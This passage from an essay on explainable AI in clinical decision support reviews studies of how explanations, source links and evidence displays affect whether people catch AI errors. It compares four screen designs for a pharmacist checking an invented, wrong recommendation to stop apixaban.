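where P(*x* | *h*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that haemoglobin falls in 80% of patients with a hidden bleed and 20% of patients without one. The ratio is 4, so the weight is 2 if we use logarithms to base 2. Among patients who have just had a hip operation, the figures might be 90% and 75%. The ratio is then only 1.2 and the weight about 0.26, so the same blood result is hardly any evidence of a hidden bleed.

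In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received a recommendation or saw only the AI's explanation. They were also slightly more likely to reject correct help than people who received a recommendation. This is promising, but a hospital using this approach would have to check that its pharmacists didn't reject too many good recommendations.

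Miller proposes evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently, with time to explore the options, and for which they are ultimately accountable. The pharmacist's decision is important and she is accountable for it, but she has many orders and about three minutes for each. Miller also concedes that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort and that people may ignore the evidence it presents, as they often ignore explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) agrees that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. A hospital could reserve evaluative AI for its most dangerous orders and give pharmacists more time for those.

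### Do cited sources help people catch errors?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of explanations and source links. They asked 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three source links, some with both and some with neither.

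The table uses the earlier formula for what approval adds, where *d* is the share of wrong answers that participants rejected and *f* is the share of right answers they rejected.

| What participants saw | *d* | *f* | Share of accepted answers that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | 53.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | 51.4% |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 48.2% |
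| Answer, explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 49.0% |

Accepting every answer would have made the last figure 50%. Participants did better than that only when they had sources, and then only slightly. One reason is that the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones, so participants without sources or explanations accepted more of them. Experts judging cases in their own field should do better.

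Explanations made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a signer needs. But participants given both sources and an explanation accepted more wrong answers than those given only sources (76.9% compared with 68.2%).

An employer might still prefer to provide both the sources and an explanation. Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a more accurate system, the explanation would raise average accuracy whenever the system was right more than about 57% of the time (8.7 / (6.5 + 8.7)).

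Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants clicked on at least one link in only about 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly more often than people who had sources but didn't open any (37.0% versus 24.2%), though most still answered incorrectly. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question, counting both right and wrong answers from Theta. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

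Participants also rated how well Theta had justified its answers. When they saw an explanation without sources, their ratings averaged 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. So a hospital can't use staff ratings of explanations to find out whether the explanations help staff catch errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes between whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable (plausibility) and whether it helps people achieve their goal (utility).

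Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, they wanted to ask one in 65.3% of cases without an explanation but only 27.6% with one. A pharmacist who doesn't ask might miss an error that a call to the ward would have revealed.

Contradictions seemed to help people notice errors. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and 69.7% of those with contradictory ones, which is still discouragingly high. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest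 having software detect and highlight contradictions.

### Putting the evidence on the screen

People read far more of the evidence in a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was, and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

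One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. All three groups could open the documents, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues suggest that people opened more documents than in earlier studies partly because they didn't have to leave the page.

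Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Half of all the verdicts were wrong, so about 33% of the ones participants used were wrong. This is much better than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research instead of choosing an answer, and they had been told that the documents were reasonably reliable. Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents improved participants' decisions.

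The study shows that explanations can replace reading the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, because people with explanations read less but didn't clearly make worse decisions. Some of them also found errors by comparing the explanation with the documents.

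In an early trial of the experiment, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. They often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay more attention to the AI. But ignoring the verdict may be sensible for a signer. If she can read the relevant evidence quickly and judge it herself, the AI has already helped by finding it.

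Warren and colleagues removed source names so that participants' opinions of particular publishers wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained about this, and some treated documents with statistics as more credible. A pharmacist shouldn't have to guess which information is credible, so each item on her screen should show its source and when it was recorded.

### How citations fail

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were all real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues, whom they cite, evaluated AI search engines and found that the answers frequently contained inaccurate citations and statements that no source supported. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources could even do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

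A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because the signer has to read it. The pharmacist's screen might link to a guideline passage about patients with permanent kidney disease, when this man's kidneys are still recovering from an operation. She will miss the problem if she only checks that the link works.

The system may also leave out a fact that counts against its recommendation. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps food scientists check a language model's answers. The model draws on a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The paper distinguishes three ways an answer can go wrong: the model may misreport the facts it retrieved, it may retrieve the wrong facts, or the database may be wrong or incomplete. A citation mainly helps the reader check whether the model misreported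 what it retrieved.

In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout. The system recognises "gout" but not "spinach", so it never looks spinach up. A table beside the answer lists the terms it recognised, and the user can discover the failure only by noticing that spinach is missing. People usually notice errors more easily than omissions, and a pharmacist checking a list of correct facts would have the same difficulty.

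VArify shows the evidence before it reveals the answer, a form of cognitive forcing. It also lets users trace each claim back to a sentence in a paper, correct what the system retrieved and generate a new answer. Six people with experience in food science tried it, and some traced discrepancies back to the evidence or used their own knowledge to spot gaps in the database. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tool helps people catch more errors. Lee and colleagues also found that users can't check an answer against a fact missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge, a limit that no such tool can remove.

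A statement of the system's limits can help her decide where else to look, if it is specific. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false statements by AI systems. In one experiment, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. The general warning in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment did make people check more, however.

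Finally, checking an output can take longer than doing the work. Suppose the pharmacist needs *w* minutes to review a case from scratch and *c* minutes to check the AI's explanation. If she rejects a share *r* of the recommendations and then reviews those cases from scratch, she will spend an average of *c* + *rw* minutes on each case. The AI saves her time only if

*c* + *rw* < *w*, or *c* < (1 − *r*)*w*

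An explanation should identify the claims that would change the recommendation if they were false, so that an expert can check those instead of every claim. If a full review takes six minutes and she rejects 12.5% of recommendations, checking must take less than 5.25 minutes to save time, because she still has to review the rejected cases in full. An explanation with eight linked claims that each take 45 seconds to check would take six minutes, so she would be better off reviewing the case herself. If only two claims decide the matter and the screen shows which two, she can check them in a minute and a half.

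### Four versions of the pharmacist's screen

Suppose the 74-year-old man had his hip operation on Monday, and it is now Wednesday night. A blood test on Tuesday morning showed that his haemoglobin had fallen and his kidney function was poor. Another test on Wednesday evening showed that his kidneys had recovered but his haemoglobin was still low. Nobody had found any sign of a bleed. The AI system used Tuesday's results because it read his record shortly before the laboratory filed Wednesday's.

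Under the hospital's guideline, a fall in haemoglobin after an operation is a reason to stop apixaban only if kidney function is also poor, because the drug can then build up in the body. The system follows the same rule, so it wrongly recommends that the man stop taking apixaban. The guideline, the results and the times below are invented.

| Version | What the screen shows | Quickest way to find the error | Time needed |
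|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendation | "Stop apixaban." | Review the whole case | 6 minutes |
| Feature weights | "Falling haemoglobin: 45%. Kidney function: 30%. Age: 10%. Other inputs: 15%." | Look up the kidney results and realise that they decide the case | 1 to 6 minutes |
| Fluent rationale | "His haemoglobin has fallen since his operation and his kidney function is poor. Apixaban may build up and cause a serious bleed, so stopping it is safer." | Look up the kidney results | 1 minute |
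| Linked claims | The list below | Read the dates | 15 seconds |

The fourth screen shows:

- **Recommendation:** Stop apixaban.
- **Haemoglobin has fallen:** Tuesday 07:10. Newer result available: Wednesday 18:40.
- **Kidney function is poor:** Tuesday 07:10. Newer result available: Wednesday 18:40.
- **Guideline:** After an operation, stop apixaban if haemoglobin has fallen and kidney function is poor. [Link to the passage]
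- **Against stopping:** He has atrial fibrillation and could have a stroke. Monday's operation may explain the fall in haemoglobin.
- **What would change the recommendation:** Adequate kidney function.
- **Limits:** The system used results filed by 18:00 on Wednesday. It can't read scanned letters.

A pharmacist who gets only the recommendation will probably find Wednesday's results if she reviews the whole case. She can then reject the recommendation and explain why the man should continue, but the AI will have saved her no time. If she approves the recommendation without a review, she can attest only that the system is reliable and that she saw no sign of an exception. Her not seeing a sign means very little, because she has hardly looked at anything that could have contained one.

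The feature weights at least show that kidney function mattered. But they don't show the result or its date, and they suggest that haemoglobin mattered more. If she checks haemoglobin first, she will find that it has fallen, and she may check nothing else. Even if she finds that the man's kidneys have recovered, she may think that 70% of the case for stopping remains. She has to know the guideline or look it up to see that none of it remains. She can't attest that she followed the steps, because the weights don't include any.

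The fluent rationale is better than the weights in one respect, because she can look up its definite claim and find that it is false. But it gives her no reason to check, since its medical reasoning is sound and "is poor" doesn't show that the result is almost two days old. The experiments with rationales suggest that many people would accept it. If she approves it without opening the results, she can attest that the conclusion follows from the facts she was given, but not that those facts are true.

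The linked claims make the error easy to see. They show her that there is a newer kidney result and that adequate kidney function would change the recommendation. After opening the result and the guideline passage, which might take another minute, she can attest that she followed the steps and found one of them wrong. On another night, when the results are up to date, she could attest that she had checked both results and the guideline passage, considered the risk of stroke and found the steps sound. She still couldn't attest that these were the system's real reasons.

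Most of this advantage comes from small details, such as the notice about newer results. The AI couldn't have written that notice when it first read the record, because it hadn't seen those results. An ordinary program has to compare the date of each cited result with the laboratory's latest results when the pharmacist opens the order. Without the notice, she might follow a link to Tuesday's report, confirm that the patient's kidney function was poor and approve the recommendation. The citation would be genuine and support the claim, but the claim would be out of date. A link that opened all his kidney results in date order would largely solve this problem.

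The fourth screen is also well suited to this particular error. Suppose instead that all the results are current and stopping apixaban looks right, but the system has missed a scanned letter from 2019 recording that the man once had a stroke. The stroke makes stopping more dangerous. Nothing on the first three screens points to the letter. On the fourth, the list of evidence against stopping would look complete, and only the note about scanned letters would give the pharmacist a reason to check them. Finding and reading the letter might take two minutes, and she would have to do the same for every patient with scanned letters, though most of the letters would contain nothing important.

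Nobody seems to have tested all these features together on pharmacists. A hospital could do so by adding test orders with old results or missing letters, giving different pharmacists different screens, and counting how often they rejected wrong recommendations and right ones. The test should include some errors that the designers of the fourth screen hadn't anticipated. One test patient should have told a nurse about a symptom that nobody wrote down, because the pharmacist can discover that only by phoning the ward.
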